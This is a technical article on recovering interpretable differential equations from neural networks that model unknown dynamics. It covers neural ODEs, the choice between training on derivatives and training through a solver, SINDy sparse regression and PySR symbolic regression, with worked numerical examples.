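# Recovering Equations from Neural Networks That Model Unknown Dynamics

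## Dynamics, networks that learn them, and what recovering an equation means

Many systems in physics, ecology and engineering change by a rule that nobody has written down. Given enough measurements, a neural network can often predict such a system. Equation recovery replaces the trained network, or one part of it, with a short formula that a person can read, usually a differential equation with a definite form and a few constants. Scientists want the equation because they expect to understand it better than the network and hope it will still hold in conditions where they have no data.

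### State, trajectory and vector field

A standard example is a population of prey, x, and the predators that eat them, y. Fronk and Petzold (2022), in *Interpretable Polynomial Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, use it with these constants:

dx/dt = 1.5x − xy

dy/dt = −3y + xy

The pair (x, y) is the state, the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. The right-hand sides make up the vector field, a function that takes any state and returns its rate of change. At (1, 1) it returns (0.5, −2), so prey are increasing and predators are decreasing. At (3, 1.5) it returns (0, 0), so nothing changes, and this state is called a rest point. As the system evolves from (1, 1), its states trace a path called a trajectory, which in this system loops around the rest point and returns to (1, 1).

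The governing equation generates a system's trajectories and is easily confused with a formula for one of them. A mass on a frictionless spring obeys d²x/dt² = −ω²x, and after it is pulled out and released, its position follows x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ). A and φ depend on how the mass was released, while ω depends on the spring and the mass. Predicting the motion after adding friction requires the differential equation. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, make the same distinction between Kepler's description of the planets' elliptical orbits and Newton's law, which produces those orbits and also applies to a spacecraft travelling to the Moon. The networks that matter for equation recovery take a state as input, because a network that maps time to position would at best yield the cosine.

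### Three kinds of network

Suppose the data are states s₀, s₁, …, s_N at a spacing Δt, and let θ stand for the network's weights. The simplest network, F, takes the current state and returns the next one. Training minimises

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₖ ‖F(sₖ; θ) − sₖ₊₁‖²

and prediction means applying F over and over. *Data-driven low-dimensional dynamic model of Kolmogorov flow* (2022) models a fluid this way, with a step of five time units. What F approximates is the flow map, the function that carries each state to the state a fixed time later. *Data Driven Governing Equations Approximation Using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also works with flow maps, so despite the title its networks hold a discrete system that approximates the governing equation, and no vector field. For the decay law dx/dt = −x the difference hardly matters, because the flow map is just multiplication by e^(−Δt). For the predators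 and prey, nobody knows a short formula for the map over a finite step, so an expression fitted to F will at best approximate something that nobody was looking for.

Alternatively, the network can return the rate of change itself. Write g for this network and ṡₖ for the derivative at sₖ:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₖ ‖g(sₖ; θ) − ṡₖ‖²

Now g is a model of the vector field, which the governing equation describes. The difficulty is obtaining ṡₖ. A simulator can supply it exactly. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained on the accelerations that their particle simulations computed, using the absolute error instead of the square. Instruments mostly record states, so the derivative has to be estimated from differences such as (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ)/Δt.

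Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, showed how to do without derivatives. In a neural ODE the network still supplies the vector field g, but training hands g to a numerical solver, which starts from s₀ and computes a predicted trajectory ŝ(t). The loss compares states with states:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₖ ‖ŝ(tₖ) − sₖ‖², where dŝ/dt = g(ŝ; θ) and ŝ(t₀) = s₀

The measurements can fall at irregular times, since the solver can stop at any time point. Adjusting the weights requires the gradient of this loss with respect to θ, which has to be computed through the solver. The training program can differentiate the solver's arithmetic step by step, or it can use the adjoint method, as Chen and colleagues did, which solves a companion equation backwards in time and needs much less memory. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability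 and model discovery in differential equation models*, describe a universal differential equation as one that keeps the terms the modeller already knows and uses a network only for the rest.

### Training through a solver or on estimated derivatives

This choice can change the constants in the recovered equation. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x, with a measurement every 0.5 time units, each measurement is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 times the one before, so the difference quotient is (0.607 − 1)/0.5 = −0.787 times the state. A network that fits these quotients perfectly has learned dx/dt = −0.787x. Training through a solver can lead to the same wrong constant. Euler's method, the crudest solver, moves the state in a straight line for a whole step, and with a step of 0.5 the loss also reaches zero at −0.787. This happens because one-step prediction with an Euler step and regression on finite differences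 have the same loss up to a constant factor, as Farenga and Manzoni (2026) show in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*.

A better solver removes most of this error. So does finer sampling (a spacing of 0.01 gives −0.995), but it also amplifies measurement noise. If each measurement has an error of about 0.01, the difference between two neighbours has an error of about 0.014. Dividing by a spacing of 0.01 gives an error of 1.4, which is larger than the derivative anywhere on a decay from 1 to 0. Brunton and colleagues smooth their derivatives for this reason. A solver-based loss never divides by Δt, and Fronk and Petzold say it also works with less frequent observations.

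Long trajectories also make training difficult. Farenga and Manzoni show that, for a single linear equation, the gradient of the solver-based loss can vanish or explode exponentially as the trajectory gets longer. A common remedy, multiple shooting, cuts the record into short segments and restarts the solver from a measured state at the beginning of each. Fronk and Petzold use the shortest possible segments, one sampling interval each.

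Published comparisons disagree on whether fitting derivatives or training through a solver works better. Melchers, Crommelin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of neural closure models for discretised PDEs*, trained networks to correct coarse simulations of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and Burgers equations. Fitting derivatives worked reasonably well on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky but poorly on Burgers, even though the derivatives came from a high-resolution simulation rather than from differences. Training through a solver took more computation but was more dependable, and they recommend it. Small errors in the vector field accumulate, which is one reason to expect this result. If the field is off by up to ε, and K bounds how sharply it varies between states, the error in the trajectory at time t can reach (ε/K)(e^(Kt) − 1). With K = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 1.5 by t = 5.

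Hu, Cui and Yang (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Network Dynamics via Universal Neural Symbolic Regression*, found the opposite for systems of many interacting units, such as epidemics, where finite differences took less computation and gave more stable results. Farenga and Manzoni also favour derivatives, but with a modified loss. They draw a straight line between successive measurements, pick a random point on it, and train the network to return the line's slope at that point. On the decay example, this rule gives −0.96 instead of −0.787 from the same data, without a solver. In their own tests, the errors were more than ten times smaller than those of the solver-based and one-step alternatives. However, their theory assumes exact measurements, and the slopes are still differences between neighbouring measurements, so the argument for using a solver on noisy data probably still holds.

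### Two complaints about the trained network

The trained network is hard to interpret whichever loss is used. Fronk and Petzold's conventional network for the predators and prey has three hidden layers of 50 units, with 5,352 weights and biases in total, while the system's equations contain only four constants. None of the weights is the growth rate of the prey. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the predictions. An ecologist could therefore study the list for a long time without learning whether predators limit the prey, let alone by what law.

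The other complaint is that the network may be unreliable in states that the data never visited. Training constrains the network where there were measurements, but elsewhere its output depends on the architecture and on how the optimisation went. Fronk and Petzold trained a conventional neural ODE on one trajectory, up to time 25, of the Van der Pol oscillator, a system that settles into the same repeating loop from almost any start. From the same starting point, the network predicted correctly up to time 80, but from a new start at (4, 4) it failed to reproduce the loop. Networks sometimes predict well outside their data. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) report progress on prediction beyond the observed regimes but still call the problem "essentially unresolved".

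### Where the methods came from

People tried to get equations directly from data before any of these networks existed. The best-known early success is *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009). Schmidt and Lipson filmed pendulums and spring-mounted carts, then ran symbolic regression, which searches over the form of a formula and its constants together. From positions and velocities, it found mostly energy laws, in which some quantity stays constant along a trajectory. When they supplied accelerations too, it found equations of motion for the simpler devices. The search took about 30 hours on 32 processor cores for the double pendulum.

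Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their search used no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) dispute this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They prove that the scoring rule, as published for systems with more than two variables, gives every candidate formula the same score. They argue that the rule Schmidt and Lipson probably used instead has consequences of Newton's or Hamilton's equations built into it. They also note that Crutchfield and McNamara had extracted equations of motion from time series in 1987. The objection about prior knowledge applies to other equation searches too, since someone always chooses the variables, the permitted operations and the score.

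Brunton and colleagues replaced the open-ended search with SINDy, a sparse regression method that fits a weighted sum of listed candidate terms and keeps only a few of them. SINDy needs far less computation, but the right terms must be on the list. Neither method involved a neural network. Chen and colleagues used a neural network to represent a vector field, and two years later Cranmer and colleagues combined the two lines of work by training graph networks, which compute a separate contribution for each pair of particles, and then running symbolic regression on the parts of the trained network. Searching for a formula in a network's inputs and outputs, rather than in the raw data, is called symbolic distillation.

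### What counts as recovery

Papers use "recovered" for results that differ in how much of the equation they recover. The most modest result is to estimate the constants in an equation whose form is taken as known. For example, given the prey equation dx/dt = ax − bxy, the fit returns a = 1.5 and b = 1. This is ordinary parameter estimation, and it returns numbers even if the assumed form is wrong.

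Recovering the form is harder. The method has to find that predation enters as the product xy rather than, say, as a rate that levels off when prey are plentiful. Two formulas can look different but define the same function, and recovering either one counts as recovering the form. When Schmidt and Lipson removed cosine from the permitted operations but kept sine, the search returned sin(θ + π/2), which equals cos(θ).

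When they removed both, it returned an approximation of the pendulum's energy law, ω² + k₁θ² − k₂θ⁴, where ω is now the angular velocity and the polynomial replaces the cosine with the first terms of its Taylor series. The truncated series is very close to the cosine near the bottom of the swing. With the pendulum upright, at θ = π, the cosine is −1, but the series cut off at the fourth power gives about 0.12. A formula distilled from a network can likewise match the network's output over the sampled states with terms that the law does not contain. Such a formula may be useful as a compact substitute for the network, but it is not evidence about the mechanism.

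So there are two separate questions to put to any distilled formula: whether it matches the network, and whether it matches the system. A case from Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, shows how far apart the answers can be. They trained neural ODEs on part of a simulated model of bacteria adapting to new nutrients, and ran symbolic regression on the networks' output. One of the true right-hand sides is

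2.079 − 3.78φ − λ − λψ

where φ and ψ are state variables and λ is a quantity computed from them. From a network trained on clean data, the search returned 2.024 − 3.54φ − λ − ψ, with a mean squared error of about 0.00002 against the network's output. That is a very faithful formula, and its last term is wrong. From a network trained on data with 5% noise it returned 2.006 − 3.67φ − λ, with an error of about 0.0002. The last term has gone, and Ioannou and colleagues explain the smaller constant by saying that the search folded the term's average value into it. Nothing in either error score would have warned a reader who did not already have the true equation.

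A formula that disagrees with its network can also be more accurate than the network. In a study of simulated dark matter, Cranmer and colleagues found that the formula they extracted from a network predicted data unlike the training set better than the network did. Requiring the formula to match the network perfectly would have ruled out this improvement.

Checking a formula against the network is much easier than checking it against the system, because one can query the network at any state and compare. Checking it against the system requires either new measurements or a simulation whose equation the researcher wrote, which is why most of the evidence in this field comes from simulations. Even then, a formula can predict well without having the right form, so Hu and colleagues score formulas on both how well they predict the states and how many of the true terms they contain. Loman and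 colleagues prove that in some partly known models, different unknown functions produce identical trajectories, so they could not be told apart even with unlimited perfect data.

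## Fitting a fixed list of candidate terms to the network's outputs

The simplest way to get an equation from a trained network is to apply SINDy to its outputs. A network that models the vector field returns a derivative for any state, and these derivatives replace the ones that SINDy normally estimates from measurements.

### The regression

Choose m states and evaluate the network at each one. The states form the rows of a matrix X, and the derivatives that the network returns form the rows of a matrix Ẋ. Then compute every candidate term at every state. With one variable, the candidates might be 1, x, x², x³ and sin x. Their values fill a third matrix, Θ(X), which has a row for each state and a column for each candidate. SINDy looks for a matrix of weights, Ξ, such that

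Ẋ ≈ Θ(X) Ξ

with most entries of Ξ equal to zero. Each column of Ξ holds the constants of one equation.

Ordinary least squares does not produce the zeros, because almost any candidate can absorb a little of the error and so receives some weight. Trying every subset of candidates would take far too long. Three variables have 56 polynomial terms up to fifth order, and 56 terms have about 7 × 10¹⁶ subsets. Brunton and colleagues use a shortcut, sequential thresholded least squares:

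1. Fit all the candidates by ordinary least squares.
2. Set to zero every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold λ.
3. Fit again with only the surviving candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more terms drop out.

In a test on simulated data from the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection, the procedure chose from 56 candidate terms for each of the three equations. It kept exactly the seven correct terms, and their constants were within 0.03% of the true values.

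An older alternative, the LASSO, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many weights to zero but also shrinks the rest. The SciML tutorial *Automatically Discover Missing Physics by Embedding Machine Learning into Differential Equations* shows this effect on a partly known predator–prey equation. A penalised regression on the network's outputs found the right terms, but with constants of −0.8 and 0.7 instead of the true −0.9 and 0.8. The regression gave the same constants when fitted to the exact values of the missing terms, so the network did not cause the error. Refitting the constants without a penalty gave −0.900 and 0.800. *Learning Gradient Flow* (2026) lists several newer algorithms for the sparse fit, including stepwise sparse regression and sparse relaxed regularized regression.

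### A worked example

Suppose a population x, in thousands of animals, follows dx/dt = x − 0.1x². It grows almost exponentially while it is small and levels off at 10. A network has learned this system with small errors:

| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dx/dt | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| Network's output | 0.93 | 1.57 | 2.41 | 1.62 |

Least squares with the candidates x, x² and x³ gives weights of about 0.997, −0.0987 and −0.00007. A threshold of 0.05 removes the cubic term, and refitting gives

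dx/dt = 0.998x − 0.0995x²

which levels off at 10.03. A threshold of 0.2 removes the quadratic term as well. The refit is then 0.314x, a law of unlimited growth.

The higher threshold fails because a term with a small weight can still make a large contribution. The quadratic term has a weight of only 0.1, but at x = 8 it is about −6.4 and cancels most of the linear term. Weights also depend on units. If the ecologist counts hundreds of animals instead of thousands, the same law becomes dx/dt = x − 0.01x², and even the threshold of 0.05 deletes the quadratic term. Rescaling the columns of Θ to a common size before the fit, as the SciML tutorial does, removes this dependence on units.

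Brunton and colleagues choose λ by trying several values and comparing the number of terms with the error on held-back data. They look for the elbow, the point after which adding terms barely reduces the error. In the example, the root-mean-square error at the four states is 0.92 with one term, 0.022 with two and 0.022 with three, so the elbow is at two terms. With a network, the held-back data should be measurements left out of its training, not more of its own outputs.

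The equation is most useful beyond the sampled states. At x = 15, the true rate of change is −7.5 and the recovered equation gives about −7.4. Extending a straight line through the network's last two outputs gives about +0.24, which would mean that a population far above its limit is still growing. The three-term fit happens to be closer at this point, at −7.49, but at x = 50 it is off by 5.5, while the two-term equation is off by 1.2. The equation extrapolates well here because x and x² were on the list and the network was accurate where it was sampled.

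### Where to query the network

It is natural to query the network along measured trajectories or ones it generates, because the training data covered these states and the outputs there should be most reliable. The SciML tutorial used 41 states along the trained model's own trajectory, spaced twice as densely as the 21 noisy measurements used to train it. A sparse regression directly on those measurements picked the wrong terms.

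Trajectories cover the state space unevenly. A population that starts at 1 soon gets close to 10 and stays there, so most samples taken at regular times are near 10. A grid gives every region the same weight, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten values per variable, six variables require a million states. A grid also includes states that the system never reached, where the network's output may be badly wrong.

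Data can have gaps even within its range. Fronk and Petzold trained a conventional neural ODE on an oscillator that spirals slowly inward, with few measurements near the centre. The network learned the centre of the vector field poorly, and they suspect this is why its predictions later failed. A regression on a regular grid would give these poor outputs the same weight as accurate ones. A sensible compromise is to use trajectories from many different starting points and discard any state that is far from a measurement.

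### Errors that do not average out

Brunton and colleagues model the error in the derivatives as independent random noise with a mean of zero. Under that assumption, the error in the fitted constants is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

Unlike random noise, a network's error is the same every time the network is evaluated at the same state, and it is similar at neighbouring states because the network is a smooth function. If the true dynamics are x − 0.1x² and the network's error is 0.02x everywhere, the regression returns 1.02x − 0.1x² with no misfit, whether it uses four states or four million. Dense sampling determines the network's function very precisely, but that function includes the error.

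Fronk and Petzold saw this kind of structure when they fitted a conventional network to 20 points from a fourth-order polynomial. In every training run, the network's curve oscillated around the data. A regression with a long list of candidate terms can fit such oscillations with high-order terms, which will then look like part of the law.

Training several networks from different starting weights reveals only the part of the error that they do not share, so it is better to refit the formula to the original data. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) does this as a final step, replacing the network in the differential equation with the distilled formula and optimising the formula's constants to fit the original measurements. For the thesis's test oscillator, rounding the adjusted constants to the nearest 0.01 then gave exactly the true equation. This step can correct a constant that the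 network got wrong, but it cannot restore a term that the regression dropped.

### Candidates that are nearly collinear

Two candidates are collinear if one is a constant multiple of the other at every sampled state. Different combinations of their weights then give the same fit. Near-collinearity is more common, and it turns small errors in the network's outputs into large errors in the weights.

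Take the logistic example again, with the same four errors, but query the network at x = 8, 8.5, 9 and 9.5. Over this narrow range x, x² and x³ are hard to tell apart, and least squares returns

dx/dt = 1.59x − 0.235x² + 0.0077x³

This formula fits the four outputs closely, but two of its constants are badly wrong, and at x = 15 it gives −3.0 instead of −7.5. The threshold of 0.05 happens to correct this by removing the cubic term, and refitting then gives 0.998x − 0.0997x². If the ecologist had counted in tens of thousands of animals, the cubic weight would have been 0.77, and the threshold would not have removed it.

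Two different candidate terms can have the same values along a single trajectory. For example, if dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −2y, starting from (1, 1), then y always equals x², so dy/dt = −2y and dy/dt = −2x² fit equally well. Brunton and colleagues had a related problem with a linear system of three variables. SINDy identified the system correctly from polynomials up to third order, but not when they added fourth- or fifth-order terms. They address this by starting with low-order terms and extending the list step by step.

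They report a more consequential case from a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, reduced to three variables, x, y and z. Once the flow settles into a regular pattern, z stays close to x² + y², so the quadratic term xz is nearly equal to the cubic expression x³ + xy². SINDy incorrectly returned cubic terms when given only the settled flow. When they added trajectories that began away from the settled pattern, it returned quadratic terms, as the physics of the fluid requires.

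Querying the network at states off the trajectory, where y and x² differ, can't show which equation is correct if the network trained only on that trajectory, because no measurement determined its output at those states. The regression will then return one of the two equations because of the network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit the data.

### When the true term is not on the list

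Suppose the list for the logistic example had contained x and x³ but not x². Least squares on the original four outputs gives 0.774x − 0.00895x³. This looks like a reasonable law for a population, with growth that slows and stops at x = 9.3, but at x = 15 it gives −18.6. (A threshold of 0.05 would remove the cubic term and leave unlimited growth again.) The misfit at the four states is 0.11, about five times that of the correct form, which gives some warning that the equation is wrong. Adding more polynomial terms to the list would shrink the misfit and make the error harder to notice.

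Some laws contain terms that are hard to cover with a fixed list. Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring the Structure of Ordinary Differential Equations*, point out that a weighted sum cannot build nested functions, so the list must include each one as a candidate. Constants inside a function cause the same difficulty. If predation levels off as x/(k + x), the regression can adjust the weight in front of this term but not k, so the list needs a separate candidate for every value of k worth considering. The vector field of the oscillator in *On Neural Differential Equations* would be very difficult to recover with SINDy without knowing beforehand that it is a ratio of polynomials.

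Weilbach and colleagues tested SINDy on simulated trajectories without measurement noise. Its error in the derivative was 0.24 for a predator-prey system, 2.19 for a damped pendulum and 1.92 for a pole balanced on a moving cart, whose equations are complicated quotients. SINDy's fixed list of terms cannot fully explain the larger errors, because two methods that search over free-form expressions did worse on the pendulum, with errors of 2.41 and 2.47. They did better than SINDy on the cart and pole, with errors of 1.23 and 0.77, although one of them had received the true constants in advance.

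Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of the list by running one sparse regression method, a relative of SINDy for systems of many interacting units, with four different lists. The first contained exactly the true terms, the second contained only basic operations, the third was missing true terms, and the fourth included redundant terms. The exact list gave the best results, and they concluded that the choice of terms is the main influence on the method's performance. Using terms discovered by their own neural method also improved the regression considerably. *Homotopy-based training of NeuralODEs for accurate dynamics discovery* (2022) reports that SINDy predicted a double pendulum's motion less accurately than a neural ODE, and suggests that a list closer to the true equation would help.

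### Results with neural ODEs

In *Structure-preserving Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Data-driven Modeling*, Lee, Trask and Stinis (2021) used the list of candidate terms itself as the right-hand side of a neural ODE, so the weights in Ξ were the only trainable parameters. They trained these weights through a solver with a LASSO-style penalty and set very small weights to zero after each update. Fronk and Petzold cite the paper as a successful use of SINDy on a neural ODE after training, but Lee, Trask and Stinis did not train a conventional network and then distill it.

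The recovered constants are very accurate. For a Van der Pol oscillator with dy/dt = −x + 2y − 2x²y, the equation recovered from 1,600 simulated trajectories was dy/dt = −1.00004x + 2.0003y − 1.9998x²y. Across five systems, the squared errors of the predicted trajectories were a million to a hundred million times smaller than those of conventional neural ODEs. All five systems are polynomial, and the candidate lists contained every true term, so the comparison mainly measures the value of knowing the right candidates.

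Removing small weights during training mattered a great deal. Without it, the fits for the simpler systems kept the correct terms but also included many spurious ones with weights of around 0.001. The fit for the Lorenz system was much worse. Instead of dx/dt = −10x + 10y, it began 0.57x + 4.53y − 0.95xz + 0.45yz. The candidate list for that run also included cubic terms, while the successful run used only quadratic ones, so the longer list may be partly responsible.

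Near-collinearity affected the fit for Lee and colleagues' frictionless pendulum, where q is the angle and p the momentum. The true law is dp/dt = −6 sin q, but the fit returned −5.891 sin q − 0.107q. Because sin q is close to q for small angles, the fit could divide the weight between the two terms, and their weights add up to −5.998. When the pendulum is upright (q = π), the true force is zero but the formula gives −0.34. The fit also added small terms in q and q³ to the other equation, dq/dt = p, and the fitted system did not conserve energy. When the group instead fitted a formula for the energy and derived the motion from it, the spurious terms disappeared.

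Deng and Messner (2025), in *A Data-Driven Method for Modeling Creep-Fatigue Stress-Strain Behavior Using Neural ODEs*, applied SINDy to a black-box network trained on laboratory data. The data came from 19 tests in which a machine repeatedly stretched and compressed samples of a nickel alloy at 950°C. They used 15 tests for training and 4 for validation. The network's state consisted of the stress and two unmeasured internal variables. After training, they took states and derivatives from the network, listed all polynomial terms up to third order in the three state variables and the strain rate, and ran thresholded least squares with λ = 0.05.

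The result is hardly sparse, since the equation for the stress alone keeps 30 of the 35 possible terms. Deng and Messner argue that it is still more interpretable than the network because it shows explicitly how the stress rate depends on each variable and fits on a page. They also linearise the equations around the unloaded state and find that small disturbances die out, though one could get the same result by differentiating the network. The individual terms are harder to interpret because the internal variables have no agreed physical meaning. Several terms also have large coefficients of opposite sign, such as −18.8x₁² + 25.2x₁x₂ − 7.8x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the two internal variables. Near-collinear candidate terms would produce this pattern, but the paper does not test for collinearity.

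Nobody knows the true law for this alloy, so the models can only be compared by how well they predict. The network had a lower error than the standard engineering model, the Chaboche model, which has 12 constants. The distilled equations did only about as well as the Chaboche model, so converting the network to a formula lost the network's gain in accuracy.

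## Searching over free-form expressions and choosing one

Symbolic regression builds formulas from variables, constants and a few permitted operations, so it needs no list of candidate terms. It tunes the constants as it searches, so it can find both the form of a law like x/(k + x) and the value of k. But the number of possible formulas is enormous, and the search usually ends with a dozen or so good ones, from which the researcher has to choose.

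### Formulas as trees

Search programs store a formula as a tree in which every operation, variable and constant is a node. For y/(y + 1), the top node is division. One branch leads to y, and the other leads to a plus sign with y and 1 beneath it. The usual measure of a formula's complexity is its number of nodes, which is five in this example.

This measure depends on which operations the user permits. If the program can multiply but not take powers, it has to write r³ as r × r × r, which has five nodes. With a power operation, r³ has three. Users can also count some operations as more than one node. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, a tool for distilling parts of neural networks, counted each exponential or logarithm as three nodes when they searched for force laws.

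### How PySR searches

SymTorch passes the search to PySR, an open-source program that evolves formulas by altering copies of the ones that fit well. The steps below follow Tan and colleagues' summary, and the default settings come from PySR's *API Reference*.

1. Create several separate populations of formulas (31 populations of 27 by default).
2. Hold a tournament. Draw a few formulas at random from one population (15 by default) and rank them by a fitness that combines error and complexity. The best wins with probability 0.982. If it loses, the next best gets the same chance, and so on.
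3. Copy the winner and alter the copy. This is usually a mutation, which adds, deletes or changes a node or rearranges part of the tree. About 2.6% of the time it is a crossover, in which two formulas swap branches.
4. Accept or reject the altered copy, with a probability that depends on its fitness.
5. After many tournaments, simplify formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and tune their constants with a numerical optimiser.
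6. Let a few formulas migrate to other populations, and start again.

All the while, PySR keeps a record of the best formula it has found at each complexity.

Suppose the target is y/(y + 1). A mutation can reach it from y × (y + 1) by changing one node. A crossover can reach it from y/2 and y + 1 by replacing the 2 with the second formula. Tuning the constants matters because y/(y + 5) has the right form but may fit worse than a wrong formula, and it could lose its tournaments before a mutation changed the 5 to a 1. Separate populations make one early success less likely to take over the whole search. By default, PySR tracks how common each complexity is and uses that instead of a fixed complexity penalty, so that the search keeps exploring formulas of all sizes.

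### Why extra variables make the search so much harder

In a tree whose operations all take two inputs, l nodes consist of (l − 1)/2 operations and (l + 1)/2 ends. Each end can hold any of m variables or a constant, and each branching point can hold any of o operations. The number of possible shapes grows roughly fourfold with every added operation. *Vertical Symbolic Regression* (2023) combines these factors into an upper bound on the number of trees, which grows as

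(4(m + 1)o)^((l − 1)/2)

With four operations and two variables, this comes to about 6 × 10¹¹ for trees of 15 nodes. With six variables it is about 2 × 10¹⁴, nearly 400 times as many. For trees of five nodes, adding the same four variables multiplies the count by about five. Extra variables therefore enlarge the search most when the law is long. Tan and colleagues reduced the problem before searching by replacing the coordinates of two particles with their separations, Δx and Δy, and the distance r.

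Many of these trees are the same function written differently. For one small set of operations, *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) counted 80,407 distinct expressions of up to 10 nodes and about 50 times as many trees. The duplication grows exponentially with length, and an evolutionary search wastes much of its time on duplicates. Listing all the distinct expressions of up to 12 nodes, just over a million, took 5 to 10 hours on one processor core. Checking every formula becomes impractical a little beyond that length. The longest formula in the AI Feynman benchmark, a standard set of physics equations, has 40 nodes. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) calculates that there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label that tree shape alone.

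There is probably no fast method that always finds the best formula. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is deciding whether given whole numbers, with repeats allowed, can add up to a target. For example, checking whether 6, 9 and 20 can add up to 43 becomes a symbolic regression problem with one data point, x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 43, and addition as the only operation. A formula with zero error exists only if the numbers can add up to the target. None exists for 43, but x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃ works for 44. Allowing constants does not make the problem easier, because a second data point with every value equal to zero forces any added constant to be zero.

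The theorem concerns the worst case, and its data do not resemble measurements of a physical system, so it leaves open whether short laws in a few variables are usually easy to find. Longer laws appear to be harder, since *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, reports that all known algorithms have trouble recovering equations as complexity increases.

### Choosing a formula from the Pareto front

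PySR's record of the best formula at each complexity gives a Pareto front, the set of formulas for which no simpler formula fits as well. A long formula can nearly always fit slightly better than a short one, so the lowest error is a poor guide. PySR's score measures how much each step along the front reduces the logarithm of the loss, per added node:

scoreⱼ = −ln(lossⱼ / lossⱼ₋₁) / (complexityⱼ − complexityⱼ₋₁)

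Halving the loss with two extra nodes scores ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35.

Tan and colleagues published a front for particles that act on each other with a 1/r² force. They had trained a network in which one part computes the effect of each particle on another, and searched for a formula for one output of that part. The x-component of a 1/r² force is proportional to Δx/r³ and the y-component to Δy/r³. The output should be a fixed mixture of the two, multiplied by the other particle's mass, m₂. These are the last five formulas on the front, where c is a small constant that differs from row to row:

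| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | cΔx/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | c m₂Δx/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | c m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | c m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | c(m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ + 0.08 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

From complexity 1 to 9 the loss barely changes, falling from 0.0888 to 0.0877, because none of those formulas has the right dependence on distance. The steps to complexity 16 and 18 each cut the loss roughly in half. At complexity 20 the search adds 0.06 to the mass, a change that has no physical meaning and barely lowers the loss.

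The formula at complexity 18 has the correct form, and its score is the highest by a small margin. If its loss had been 0.0132 instead of 0.0128, it would have scored lower than the formula at complexity 16, which gets the distance right but the direction wrong because it gives Δx and Δy equal weight.

PySR's default rule, called "best", avoids this near miss. It picks the formula with the highest score among those whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest on the front, here 0.0188. This excludes the formula of complexity 16.

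The same rule would have done harm in another published case. The documentation of Diffrax, a library of differential-equation solvers, includes a worked example titled *Symbolic Regression*, which distills a neural ODE trained on the oscillator from *On Neural Differential Equations*:

dx/dt = y/(1 + y)

dy/dt = −x/(1 + x)

The example selects by score alone and gets y/(y + 1.012) and −x/(x + 1.047), which both have the correct form. The default rule would have excluded them because longer formulas on the two fronts have less than half their loss. It would have chosen 1.076y/(y + 1.053) and −1.246(x − 0.027)/(x + 1.219) instead. These longer formulas match the network more closely than the true equations do, so their extra constants must be fitting the network's errors.

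Noise also affects the score by limiting how low the loss can go, so even a correct term may reduce the logarithm of the loss very little. When Ioannou and colleagues ran PySR directly on noisy data from their bacterial model, the top score for one equation went to 1.41 − λ, at complexity 4. The loss kept falling, from 0.0076 at complexity 4 to 0.0056 at complexity 16, but in steps too small to score well.

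No scoring rule can pick the right expression in all of these cases, so it is safer to treat the whole front as the result of the search. Tan and colleagues also distilled the arithmetic of a small language model. For three of the four tasks, the correct formula was on the front, but another formula scored higher in PySR. They take this as a sign that the model mostly does the arithmetic correctly but makes some systematic errors, which the higher-scoring formula fits.

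### A better fit to the derivatives can give a worse trajectory

All these losses compare derivatives at sampled states, but the trajectory is usually what matters, and the two can rank formulas differently. Suppose the true law is dx/dt = −x, and the search finds −x + 0.05 and −0.9x. Over states spread evenly between 0 and 1, −x + 0.05 looks better, with a root-mean-square derivative error of 0.050 against 0.058 for −0.9x. But when simulated from x = 1, −x + 0.05 settles at 0.05 instead of 0, while −0.9x decays a little too slowly but still approaches 0. Over the first ten time units, the root-mean-square trajectory error is 0.046 for −x + 0.05 and 0.017 for −0.9x.

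In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) studied a simulated magnet that a controller keeps floating above a coil. To quickly find inputs that make the controller violate its specification, they trained a neural ODE on a few experiments and distilled it into formulas with the same search engine that PySR uses. The formula with the lowest error in the derivative had a complexity of 30, but a formula of complexity 23 matched the data better when they simulated whole trajectories.

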